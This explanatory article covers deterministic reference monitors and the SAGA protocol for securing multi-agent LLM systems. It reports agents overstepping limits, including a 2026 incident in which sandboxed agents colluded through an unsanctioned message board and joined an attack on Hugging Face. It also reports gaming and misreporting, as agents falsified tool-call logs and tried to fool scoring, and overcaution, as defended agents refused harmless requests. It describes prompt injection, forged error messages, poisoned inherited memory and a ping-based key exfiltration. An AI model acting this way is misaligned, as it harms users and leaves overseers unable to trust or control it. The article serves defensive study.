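# Trusted non-generative components in multi-agent LLM systems and what they guarantee

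## What a trusted non-generative component is

A trusted non-generative component is deterministic software, containing no language model, that sits between AI agents and something they could damage. A security guarantee depends on this software working correctly, and is supposed to hold even if the agents are mistaken, manipulated or hostile. Examples are a gatekeeper in front of a database, an interpreter that runs a plan, a tracker of trust labels and a proof checker. Operating systems have used a kernel in this way for decades to keep untrusted programs out of each other's files. Applying the idea to agents built on large language models (LLMs) is recent, and most of the work is in preprints from 2025 and 2026.

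An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop. It reads, picks an action, sees the result and continues. It can call tools, read and write memory, and message other agents. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as hybrid software, in which a model plans and ordinary code carries out the steps. Developers often split a large task among several agents, which pass work to each other through a shared memory. This is any store that several agents read and write, such as a state file, a database, a message board or a vector index (a store searched by similarity of meaning). What one agent writes there becomes part of the text that another agent's model later reads.

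Malicious text stored in an agent's memory can do harm long after the attacker has gone. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which an instruction hidden in a web page or document made the app save the attacker's text among the user's "Memories". From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server in the URL of an invisible image. That attack involved a single agent, but when agents share a memory, one can store a poisoned entry and another can act on it.

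### The invoice

Suppose a company owes a supplier 4,200 euros and leaves the payment to three agents that share a memory. A research agent reads the supplier's e-mails, invoices and website, and writes down the name, amount and account number. A bookkeeping agent compares the invoice with the order and marks it approved. A payments agent reads the approved record and calls the bank's payment tool. An attacker who can only send e-mail wants to change the account number in that record.

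The attacker could send an e-mail telling the agent to ignore the old bank details and save new ones. This is prompt injection, meaning text in the material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it came from its user. The attacker could also send an ordinary-looking invoice with a false account number and no instruction. Kim and colleagues list this separately as malicious data injection, and their examples include attacker-supplied values for financial parameters. An agent that never obeyed injected instructions would still copy the false number. A compromised agent, one whose outputs an attacker partly or fully controls, could plant either kind of text for the other two agents.

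### Why a model cannot vouch for what it reads

Ordinary computer systems are built to keep commands and data apart. A processor can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, and a database can accept a query template separately from the values a user typed, so that those values cannot be executed as commands. An LLM has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and an attacker's e-mail as one sequence of tokens and processes them all through the same attention mechanism, as *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out.

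As substitutes, developers use delimiters around untrusted text, role labels, and warnings in the prompt. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary. LLMON goes further by training the model on typed blocks with identifiers, so that it carries out only instructions that an explicit call names. But this behavior is still learned, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have repeatedly bypassed learned separators and conjectures that they always will.

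Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the conjecture into a theorem. Their argument starts from the fact that a model maps each token to one vector, whoever wrote it. Take any internal representation and ask whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. With equal odds beforehand, the best possible classifier errs with probability

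P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.98 the classifier is still wrong once in a hundred tries. The next step is that untrusted tokens enter the same weighted sums from which the model computes its decision to call a tool. Finally, no finite amount of training can certify that the model behaves alike over the infinitely many ways of encoding the same content.

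This preprint is by three independent researchers and should be read with some caution. For raw token vectors the overlap is close to trivial, since the word "pay" has the same vector in an order and in an e-mail. For the richer representations deeper in the network, where the decision to call a tool forms, the overlap is an assumption. Pant and colleagues defend it by pointing to adversarial suffixes, strings of near-meaningless tokens that flip a model from refusal to compliance. Their conclusion is also only that nobody can certify a model, which is weaker than showing that every model will fail. The argument clearly does not apply where a mechanism outside the model decides on tool calls and memory writes.

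Such a mechanism would still be useful even if instructions could be perfectly separated from data. Agents sometimes should follow instructions they find during a task, such as those in a tool's documentation, and separation would not catch a false account number, because it is not an instruction.

### Propose, check, act

The remedy is to let the agent propose actions but not carry them out. In the invoice example, the loop works as follows.

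1. The payments agent proposes a call: pay 4,200 euros to account X for this invoice.
2. The component intercepts the call and reads the recipient, the account and the amount out of it.
3. It compares them with the policy, the written rules by which it allows or refuses an action, and with the record of what has happened so far. Is the account in the supplier register? Does the amount match the invoice? Is there an approval that no earlier payment has used up?
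4. If every answer is yes, the component itself calls the bank, with a credential that no agent holds. Otherwise it refuses.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) defines the same loop as a function. Given an event e, the history τ and a contract C, the monitor returns Allow if e is admissible under C after τ, and otherwise Deny with a reason. The monitor checks only intercepted effects, never the agent's intentions or internal state.

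Much of the security depends on the details of such a loop. *Agenra* (2026), an authorisation system whose core is written and verified in the proof language Lean, deducts the approval before the tool runs so that a second call cannot reuse it. *Kairos* (2026) holds back effects, such as payments, and validates them just before release. It also has to tell the agent when it refuses one, because the agent will otherwise continue as if the effect had happened. A sound policy lists what it permits rather than what it forbids. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains that a mistake in a list of permissions usually causes a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through unnoticed.

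### The reference monitor

Security engineers call this kind of checkpoint a reference monitor. The classic statement is Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Keeping outsiders off the machine was no longer enough, because the threat now came from legitimate users who could write programs. A compromised agent is much like such a user, since it already has a login and a set of tools. Anderson set three requirements for a reference monitor.

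- **Complete mediation.** Every access goes through the monitor, and no other path leads to the protected resource. (The name is Saltzer and Schroeder's; they extended the demand to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance.)
- **Tamper resistance.** Nobody under the monitor's control can alter it or its rules.
- **Verifiability.** The monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. In the second volume, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof.

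He then compared GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, with the list. GCOS III checked the memory references of user programs but suspended the check whenever the system worked on a user's behalf, so mediation was incomplete. It was also far too big to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

Papers on current systems make the same three claims. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a proxy between a model and its tools. ARM mediates completely because it is the only proxy on the route, resists tampering because it runs in a separate process, and can be verified because its four layers of rules have fixed meanings and any one of them can deny a call. The mediation claim depends on the system being deployed as the paper specifies.

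That is often where failures occur. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, agents under evaluation in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 could not open network connections directly, but they could reach a shared service that delivered software packages and could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. Agents in separate sandboxes also exchanged messages through the service's writable storage. In the invoice example, the equivalent would be a payments agent that cannot call the bank's payment tool but has a browser open to the bank's website.

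A rule in the prompt meets none of the requirements. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that the rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it is meant to control, so that text can override it.

### The trusted computing base

Security always depends on other components besides the monitor. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines the trusted computing base as the small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. The official US definition, in NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, is the totality of protection mechanisms that enforce a security policy. Calling a component "trusted" therefore means that its failure would break the guarantee, not that it is reliable, and designers want as few trusted components as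 possible.

Lampson and colleagues also explain how a small trusted base can control a large, unreliable system. Collecting the evidence for a decision may take searches across many distant machines, but a very simple algorithm can check that the evidence is sufficient, and only the checker and its cryptography need to be trusted. An LLM agent is well suited to the collecting. If it searches a hundred e-mails for a purchase order and returns the wrong one, the check fails and the payment stops. Lampson and colleagues call this property "fail-secure", meaning that a fault outside the trusted base can cause a request to be wrongly refused but never wrongly granted.

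*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the sandboxes, the policy and the monitor in an agent system's trusted computing base, but excludes the model. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) calls the model an untrusted code generator but still includes its weights and system prompt in the base, because a compromise of either would undermine security. That may describe many deployed systems accurately, but if the base includes the weights, any guarantee that rests on it is only as reliable as the model's behaviour.

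An honest list of what a system has to trust tends to be long. Agenra has a verified core, but it still has to trust the Python code that passes calls to that core, declarations of where data came from, scanner verdicts, the behaviour of external tools and the judgement of human reviewers.

### Deterministic, but not therefore correct

A deterministic component gives the same verdict whenever the request, the policy and the recorded state are the same, so if the policy is wrong about a request, the component repeats the mistake every time. For example, the coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its allow-list let the network command ping run without approval. Attackers hid an instruction in a code file that made the agent read secret keys and send them out inside the name lookup that ping performs, and the check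 allowed the command because ping was on the list.

The specification gap is the difference between the property a component checks and what people wanted. For example, a component might enforce the rule "pay only the account number stored in the supplier's record". If an attacker has changed the record, the component will follow the rule correctly and pay the attacker. The gap can also come from misreading a request. *Tether* (2026) notes that earlier monitors assumed structured calls with explicit targets, whereas an agent at a terminal issues shell commands whose effects are hard to determine from the text. Tether therefore separates the engine that infers what a command does from the verified engine that applies the policy. If the inference is wrong, the verified engine will correctly apply the policy to the wrong effects. *Kairos* observes that some permissions depend on an intent nobody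 can specify in advance, so a yes-or-no monitor must err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through.

Tether reports that many production systems use an LLM judge to review each proposed command before it runs. These judges can consider intent, and they stop real attacks, but they are not trusted non-generative components, and randomness is only part of the reason. A judge set to give repeatable answers would be deterministic, but a small change in wording could still turn a refusal into an approval. It also has no contract specifying which actions it will allow after which histories, so there is nothing to prove its behaviour against. And because it reads text that the agent controls, it is exposed to the same manipulation as the agent. Some designs still include an LLM classifier in the trusted base, and their guarantees then depend on its error rate.

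With explicit rules, a person can find the line that allowed ping and delete it. As long as the enforcement stays correct and unchanged, narrowing the set of permitted actions never allows something the old rules blocked. Retraining a judge model to block ping might cause it to allow other actions it used to block.

### What a guarantee is about

Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use, which correspond to confidentiality, integrity and availability. When agents share memory, it also matters whether they are working from the same facts and, in the case of the invoice, whether those facts are true.

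| Guarantee | What it means for the invoice | What can happen while it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Only an authorised step can change the account number | An authorised agent enters a false number |
| Confidentiality | Bank details reach only permitted readers | The attacker replaces a number they cannot read |
| Consistency | All three agents act on the same version of the record | All three agree on the attacker's account |
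| Truth of content | The account really belongs to the supplier | The supplier gets the money twice |
| Availability | The payment can go out on time | The money reaches the attacker on time |

A trusted non-generative component can enforce integrity, confidentiality and consistency by checking requests, labels and versions. It cannot enforce truth in the same way, because the relevant facts lie outside the computer. A digital signature establishes who sent a document, not whether its contents are right, and Agenra's monitor checks that an approval exists, not whether the reviewer judged well. A policy can make lying harder, for example by requiring two independent sources to confirm an account number before it changes, which Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege. Availability often conflicts with integrity, since a component that refuses every payment fully preserves integrity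 but prevents suppliers from being paid.

### How strong the evidence is

The best support for a claim such as "no money leaves for an account outside the supplier register" is a proof that it holds whatever an attacker does. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* contains a result of this form, which covers every sequence of actions an agent might propose and assumes nothing about how the LLM behaves. The monitor tests each event before allowing it, and a history in which every event has passed the test satisfies the contract, so the monitor does not need to predict what the agent will do. The result still assumes that every event reaches the monitor, which would not have been true in GCOS III, and that the monitor interprets each event correctly, which is difficult with terminal commands.

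A proof over a bounded model covers only the cases within its bounds. For example, a program might try every order in which three agents can make up to five writes each and find that the register never ends up in a forbidden state. That result does not cover a fourth agent or a sixth write. The model may also leave out something the real system does, such as crash between two writes. *Agenra* distinguishes guarantees that hold for the deployed core from those that hold only under further conditions. It separates both from its offline analysis, which explores supplied results without authorising any live call.

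Then there are measured rates, above all the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal in a test. If a hundred poisoned invoices all fail, the true rate for invoices drawn the same way is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about 3 per cent. That bound may not hold against a real attacker, who searches for an invoice that works. Anderson made this point about the "tiger teams" that the military hired to break into its own computers. Their results depended heavily on who was on the team, and when a team failed to get in, one could conclude only that the system's security was unknown. Yet a rate is the only evidence available for some questions, such as how often the research agent believes a forged letterhead, because nobody can derive the answer from the code of the component that guards the bank.

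## How agents manipulate one another through messages and memory

A component that stops an attacker who can only send e-mail may do nothing against one who controls an agent. Every guarantee therefore comes with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. The table lists four attackers, from weakest to strongest.

| Attacker | Can write | Can read | Can forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside text only | Web pages, e-mails and files that an agent may open | Nothing inside the system at the start | The look of an error message, a letterhead or a status report |
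| One compromised agent | Messages, memory entries and instructions to new agents, within that agent's permissions | Whatever that agent reads | Its own account of what it did and saw |
| Several colluding agents | Whatever any of them can write | Whatever any of them can read | Agreement between sources that look independent |
| A compromised trusted channel | Any message or record the channel carries | All traffic on the channel | Other agents' names, and the record of what happened |

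This order assumes that the system can identify the author of each message and memory entry. If agents can post to a shared memory under any name, one compromised agent can pose as all the others and gain much of the power described in the last row.

### Outside text only

The weakest attacker has no direct access to any agent. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) assumed that every agent is benign and that the attacker controls only a web page, file, image or recording that some agent opens while working. They tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though Crew AI worked only with the two OpenAI models. They counted an attack as successful if the team tried to run the attacker's program on the user's machine.

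With a malicious web page, the average success rate was 45 per cent on MetaGPT, 53 per cent on Crew AI and between 58 and 64 per cent on AutoGen, depending on how AutoGen chose the next agent to act. When AutoGen's agents took turns in a fixed order and ran on GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded every time. Three known prompt-injection templates, used as a baseline, succeeded in 0 or 1 per cent of runs. The averages are rough, since the four per-model figures for the fixed-order set-up have a plain mean of about 77 per cent, but the paper gives an average of 58. The models also date from 2024, so the rates are poor evidence about current ones, although the weakness lies in how the frameworks pass information around.

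Agents in a team send each other data, which is the content of the work, such as the text of a document, and metadata, which they use to coordinate, such as status reports, error messages and progress notes. The orchestrator, the agent that decides who acts next, relies on the metadata. In these frameworks both arrive as text, and an agent that opens a document passes on what it found there. If the document resembles an error message, the orchestrator can mistake it for the agent's own report of an obstacle. The orchestrator then changes the plan to get around the obstacle, as its designers intended it to do with real ones. Security engineers call the agent that passed on the text a confused deputy, meaning a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

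Training models to refuse harmful requests gave little protection. When the researchers asked directly for the same kind of harmful code, GPT-4o refused 72 per cent of the time and never ran it. But the web-page attack succeeded in 58 to 90 per cent of runs with GPT-4o, depending on the set-up. A team could act unsafely even when one of its agents behaved safely. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported only success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the program, so the file-reading agent wrote it instead.

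A filter on incoming text would also have missed some of the attacks. On AutoGen, attacks that used a screenshot of the malicious page, with no machine-readable text, succeeded in 27 to 36 per cent of runs on average. On Crew AI, attacks that sent the user's personal data to the attacker succeeded in 3 to 65 per cent of runs, depending on the models and whether the attack came from a file or a web page.

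These numbers probably overstate the contrast with ordinary prompt injection. A forged error message is also planted text, and the baseline used fixed templates rather than an attacker who adapts. Triedman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lee and Tiwari (2024) in which injected prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent led teams running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions over 80 per cent of the time. The narrower finding that a filter for commands will miss text written as a report seems likely to hold up.

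Ordinary programs avoid this confusion because the operating system, not the file, reports whether a file opened. A deterministic tool layer could do the same for agents by delivering status in a separate field that document text never enters. In the invoice example, an attachment might contain a line that looks like the bookkeeping agent's note of approval. If the research agent copies the line into the shared memory, the payments agent may take it for a real approval. A component that accepts approvals only with the bookkeeping agent's own credential would reject the copied line, but it would not stop a false invoice that the bookkeeping agent itself approves.

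### One compromised agent

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) assumes that an attacker has already taken over one agent, such as an e-mail assistant that reads messages from strangers. The attacker can then write whatever that agent can write, including the instructions for any new agent it creates. The paper also assumes that the server and the network are sound, and that the user means well but cannot inspect every message between agents.

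An agent may well follow a malicious instruction from another agent. Cai and colleagues cite work by Lupinacci and colleagues in which models that resisted a malicious instruction from outside obeyed the same instruction every time it came from another agent.

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such an instruction spreads far enough to do damage. The researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different roles that could all message one another. Once normal work had begun, they sent one agent an instruction meant to make the team wreck the laboratory. They never chose the manager, whose messages carry authority, or the agent that operates the robot, which would probably have obeyed at once without telling the others. The instruction therefore had to spread from agent to agent, like a computer worm, before it could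 cause harm.

They ran 36 simulations with each of five OpenAI models without a defence, then 36 more per model with each of four defences. Without a defence, the laboratory survived 76.7 per cent of runs on average, and only 50 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. All four defences added text to the agents' prompts or memories. Safety instructions told the agents to beware of suspicious messages, while "vaccines" gave them a false memory of having handled a malicious message well. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also warns the others. Average survival rose to 83.3 per cent with passive vaccines, to 87 or 88 per cent with either kind of instruction, and to 90 per cent with active vaccines. Some models reached 100 per cent, but 36 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8 per cent.

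The defences also made some agents less useful. In a second experiment, with 5,400 trials, Peigné and colleagues sent agents odd but harmless requests. Defended agents tended to refuse more of them, though not with every model. This is unsurprising, because the defences work by making agents suspicious, and a suspicious agent cannot reliably tell a strange request from a dangerous one. A language model graded both experiments, which adds some error. The models tested are also older, so the results do not show how well current ones would resist manipulation.

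#### Memory that new agents inherit

A compromised agent does not need to persuade other agents if they begin with a copy of its memory. Cai and colleagues studied this in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. When an OpenClaw agent creates a subagent that can hold a continuing conversation, the subagent receives the parent's full context, including its chat history and tool settings. Write m(a) for the memory of parent a, m(b) for the memory of its child b, and ε for a poisoned entry. If creation copies everything, then

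m(b) = m(a), so if ε ∈ m(a), then ε ∈ m(b).

The same step applies when b creates its own child, so one poisoned entry in the first agent reaches every descendant. Cleaning the parent afterwards does not remove the copy that the child received at creation.

In one test, the researchers gave the main agent a rule to read out a certain file whenever a keyword appeared. They then had it create a subagent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When the keyword came up in the subagent's conversation, the subagent read out the file, although nobody had given it the rule directly. OpenClaw also gave subagents every tool except four for managing sessions, so a subagent that inherited an instruction also had the tools to carry it out. In another test, one subagent received a message instructing it to shut down a sibling, and it complied even though the sibling was still working. An attacker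 could use such a message to shut down an agent that checks the others.

The researchers reproduced the effects with models from five other vendors and concluded that the fault lies in the framework rather than in any one model. Their tests show that the effects can occur but do not measure how often. The results also do not apply equally to every framework. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start subagents from a prompt written for their role, so a poisoned entry reaches a subagent only if the parent includes it.

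The fixes that Cai and colleagues propose are deterministic:

- A registry sets each subagent's tools when its parent creates it, according to its role, and a parent cannot grant a tool that it does not have itself.
- A filter passes on only those parts of the parent's memory that the child's role entitles it to see.
- A shared log records each withdrawal of a memory entry, and the child has to consult it before acting on that entry.

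The filter depends on correct labels for each part of the memory, and the paper leaves the labelling to future work. The log check is reliable only if the framework runs it, because a compromised child could skip it.

Suppose the research agent in the invoice example is compromised. It can enter a false account number in the supplier's record and add an invented note that the supplier confirmed the change by telephone. It cannot approve the payment if approvals need the bookkeeping agent's credential, but it can make approval look reasonable. The company might later find and delete the false number, but a subagent that the research agent had created to chase late invoices could still have it in memory and write it back.

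### Several colluding agents

A second source can expose one dishonest agent, unless that source is part of the deception. Colluding agents can confirm each other's claims and pool what they read. They can also split a forbidden action into steps that each look harmless.

Agents can act together in this way without an outside attacker, as they did in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and intended each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact through an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI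 models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally.

METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it gave the team free use of its models and could remove non-public information from the report. The transcripts were long, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. They describe these agents as often unreliable, and the counts are therefore estimates.

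#### A shared memory that nobody planned

The message board was inside the package service that all the agents could reach and that, as METR understands it, was not built to keep its users apart. According to OpenAI's technical report, the practice began in May, during training, when an agent that could not reach a file left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. On 27 June, staff traced unusual network activity to agents using the service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. OpenAI replaced the service in early July, which erased the messages, but by 8 July agents had started posting again. Within three hours of the first message on the new main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

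The package service became a shared memory as soon as agents could leave something there for others to read. No component checked what they wrote or who wrote it. Nobody had set the service up as a memory, so an inventory of the memories that developers meant to provide would not have included it.

OpenAI gives two main reasons why the agents used the board. It had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to other channels. Many agents also had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

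#### How the messages changed what agents did

One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents acted as recruiters, pressing agents with little computing budget left to run experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks but would give the group information. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90 per cent joined the attack. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the group.

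Agents also spread a mistake through the board. They had found a way to produce the test's answers without doing the tasks, but they concluded from a paper about the test that the scoring program would check their method, and they passed this on to newcomers as fact. METR's understanding is that OpenAI ran no such check. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways around a check that did not exist, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search, mainly as an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

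The agents made up rules to avoid interfering with each other's work. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file, put a hold on changes or veto a plan. Some agents followed these rules. One waited for a missing owner, announced a countdown and replaced the file only when nobody objected. Another announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead. A third found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its hold. Like a rule in a prompt, the hold could not block a write, so the store accepted it. A reference monitor in front of the store could have refused the write.

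In the invoice example, if the attacker controls both agents that serve as sources, their collusion defeats the rule that two sources must confirm a new account number. The rule can also fail when only one agent is compromised. If the bookkeeping agent reads the research agent's note before giving its own confirmation, the company may be counting one source twice. It is safer to take the second confirmation from a record the agents cannot write to, such as a register of the account numbers that suppliers gave when they signed their contracts.

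### A compromised trusted channel

The strongest attacker controls a component that the other agents or their overseers trust to be accurate, such as the software that delivers messages or records tool calls. Every agent can then do its job properly and still act on false information.

On the July message board, anyone could write under any name. One agent's reasoning, which OpenAI shared with METR, reads "Shared board unauthenticated, names can be posted by anyone." On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began publishing public keys next to their names and signing their messages with the matching private keys, which only they held. By the end of that day, METR counted at least 19 agents with public keys and 429 signed messages.

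Such a signature shows that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who that holder is, because nobody had vouched for the first message in which an agent claimed a name and published a key. The scheme lacked what security engineers call a root of trust. A trusted component could provide one by giving each agent its identity and key at the start. Somebody also has to check the signatures, and METR found one agent that seems to have acted on a signed message without checking its signature.

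The record of an agent's tool calls is another trusted channel, since overseers use it to find out what the agent did. METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined, where the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. These were small tests, and the agents' preparations were still visible earlier in the transcripts, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden cases. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. It was discussing behaviour during training, which may explain the difference. METR and OpenAI both found that the agents were mainly trying to fool automated scoring, not human reviewers.

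A log is good evidence only if the agents it describes cannot alter the software that writes it, so Anderson's requirement of tamper resistance applies to the log as well as to the check. It also applies to the shared store. METR reports that, towards the end of the period it studied, agents gained administrator rights over the package service that held their messages. Anyone with such rights over a shared memory may be able to change what everyone else reads, however carefully each agent behaves.

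In the invoice example, even if the research agent enters the correct account number and the bookkeeping agent approves it, the compromised channel could deliver a different number to the payments agent under the bookkeeping agent's name, then show the correct number in the log. The payment component could detect the change if software beside the bookkeeping agent signed each approval, including the account number, and the component checked the signature against a key it had issued itself. If the attacker also controls the payment component, the agents and their logs may all look normal, and the company may not learn of the theft until the supplier asks for its money.

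## Controlling which agents may talk to each other: SAGA

The agents on OpenAI's package service could post under any name because no trusted component had given them identities. SAGA (Security Architecture for Governing Agentic systems) provides identities through a central server called the Provider, which keeps a register of people and their agents and controls which agents may start a conversation with which others. Syros, Suri and colleagues described the design in a 2025 preprint, *SAGA*, and presented a later version at NDSS 2026, a computer security conference. They designed it for agents that run on people's own devices and deal with other people's agents, for example to arrange a meeting. A company could use the same protocol among its own agents.

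### Registration and the contact policy

People register before their agents do. The Provider uses an outside identity service to confirm that each applicant is human, so an agent cannot sign itself up. The user then registers each agent under an identifier that joins the user's e-mail address to the agent's name. The record also contains the agent's device, its network address and the public halves of three kinds of key:

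- a connection key, with which the agent proves its identity when it opens an encrypted connection;
- a long-term access key, which ties any permission the agent receives to that agent;
- a batch of one-time keys, each of which another agent can use once to request access.

The agent keeps the secret halves. The user signs the record and each one-time key, and the Provider checks these signatures before adding its own.

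The user also writes a contact policy for each agent. Each rule pairs a pattern of identifiers with a budget, the number of one-time keys a matching agent may draw. In one of the paper's examples, any agent at company.com may draw 25 keys, calendar agents there may draw 10, and Alice's calendar agent may draw 15. The most specific matching rule applies, so Alice's calendar agent gets 15. An agent that matches no rule gets none, so the policy is a list of permissions, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

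In the invoice example, the payments agent's policy could contain a single rule that allows contact from the bookkeeping agent. A compromised research agent then could not open a conversation with the payments agent.

### How an agent gains and loses access

Suppose the bookkeeping agent contacts the payments agent for the first time.

1. The bookkeeping agent asks the Provider for access. The Provider finds the matching rule, checks that some budget remains and reduces it by one. It then returns the payments agent's address, its public keys and one of its one-time keys.
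2. The bookkeeping agent checks the signatures on this information and opens an encrypted connection, on which both agents prove their identities.
3. It presents the one-time key, along with the Provider's signature on its own registration.
4. The two agents compute a shared secret by Diffie–Hellman exchange. If a is the secret half of the one-time key and b is the secret half of the bookkeeping agent's access key, each agent combines its own secret with the other's public value: (gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ. An eavesdropper sees only gᵃ and gᵇ, from which it cannot feasibly compute the result.
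5. The payments agent creates an access token, encrypts it with a key derived from the shared secret and sends it back. The token contains a random number, the times of issue and expiry, the maximum number of requests and the bookkeeping agent's public access key.

The bookkeeping agent attaches the token to every later request. The payments agent checks that the token belongs to the sender, has not expired and has requests left. The Provider is not involved in these messages. When the token expires or has no requests left, the bookkeeping agent must get another one-time key from the Provider.

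These limits restrict how much an attacker can use the access a compromised agent already has. With a budget of 15 one-time keys and a limit of 10 requests per token, the agent can send at most 150 requests before the receiving agent's owner has to renew the budget.

To block an agent, a user gives it a budget of −1, and the Provider then issues it no more keys. Users can also deactivate their own agents, but not anyone else's. It is less clear what happens to tokens a blocked agent already holds. The 2025 preprint says that a token stops working once its holder is off the contact list, but the checks it specifies for each request cover only the holder, the expiry time and the quota. Unless the receiving agent also discards the token, the blocked agent could keep using it until it expires or its quota runs out. This matters much more if tokens last a day than if they last a minute.

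### What the proofs and tests cover

Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who can register malicious agents, take over legitimate ones, copy an agent, share its keys and try to create many false identities. The attacker cannot break the cryptography, steal a user's credentials or subvert the Provider. In *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a talk on the project, Nita-Rotaru says that SAGA does not try to defend against prompt injection or control what an agent's code does.

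The conference version of *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2026) models the protocol in Verifpal and ProVerif, two programs that analyse cryptographic protocols. The modelled attacker can intercept, alter, replay and invent any message on the network, but cannot break encryption or forge signatures. *SAGA* proves that, against this attacker, communication between agents stays secret and that registrations and messages are authentic. The proofs assume an honest Provider and do not cover errors in the program code or an agent that misuses its own valid keys.

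The researchers also ran eight attacks against their implementation. Seven failed, including attempts to use an expired token, another agent's token or another agent's registration. In the eighth, a malicious agent with a valid token could keep sending requests until the token ran out. The conference slides count all eight as mitigated, although SAGA only limits the last one. Each attack tests one rule of the protocol, so the results show that the implementation applies those rules but don't rule out other successful attacks.

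The preprint also claims that token limits protect against attacks like those of Triedman and colleagues. This seems too strong, because such an attack may need only one forged error message, which any useful quota would allow.

The protocol adds little delay. For m requests, the extra time is approximately

(R + c) × ⌈m/Q⌉,

where R is the round-trip time to the Provider, c is about 7 milliseconds of cryptographic work, Q is the number of requests per token, and the brackets mean rounding up. With ten requests per token and the two agents and the Provider on three different continents, the estimated overhead was 0.165 seconds on tasks that took between 28 and 365 seconds. That is less than 0.6 per cent, mainly because language models are slow.

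### A compromised Provider

All of this depends on the Provider. The conference version runs it on several machines using Raft, a protocol that keeps a service going when some machines fail but does not protect against machines that send false information. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines what an attacker could do from inside the Provider. The attacker could admit users without checking that they are human, steal passwords, ignore an order to revoke an agent, or hand out one-time keys that the policy forbids.

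The strongest remedy Laws and colleagues tested requires a quorum of machines to agree on each operation, so that a few compromised machines cannot determine the result on their own. For the most common requests, its throughput was about 1 per cent of ordinary SAGA's. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95 per cent of the throughput, and having a few agents send the Provider test requests kept about 85 per cent. But these faster methods mostly detect misbehaviour after it has begun, which is too late if a password has already been stolen. Laws and colleagues therefore suggest a hybrid in which only the agents with the most privileges use the quorum.

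### What a valid signature leaves open

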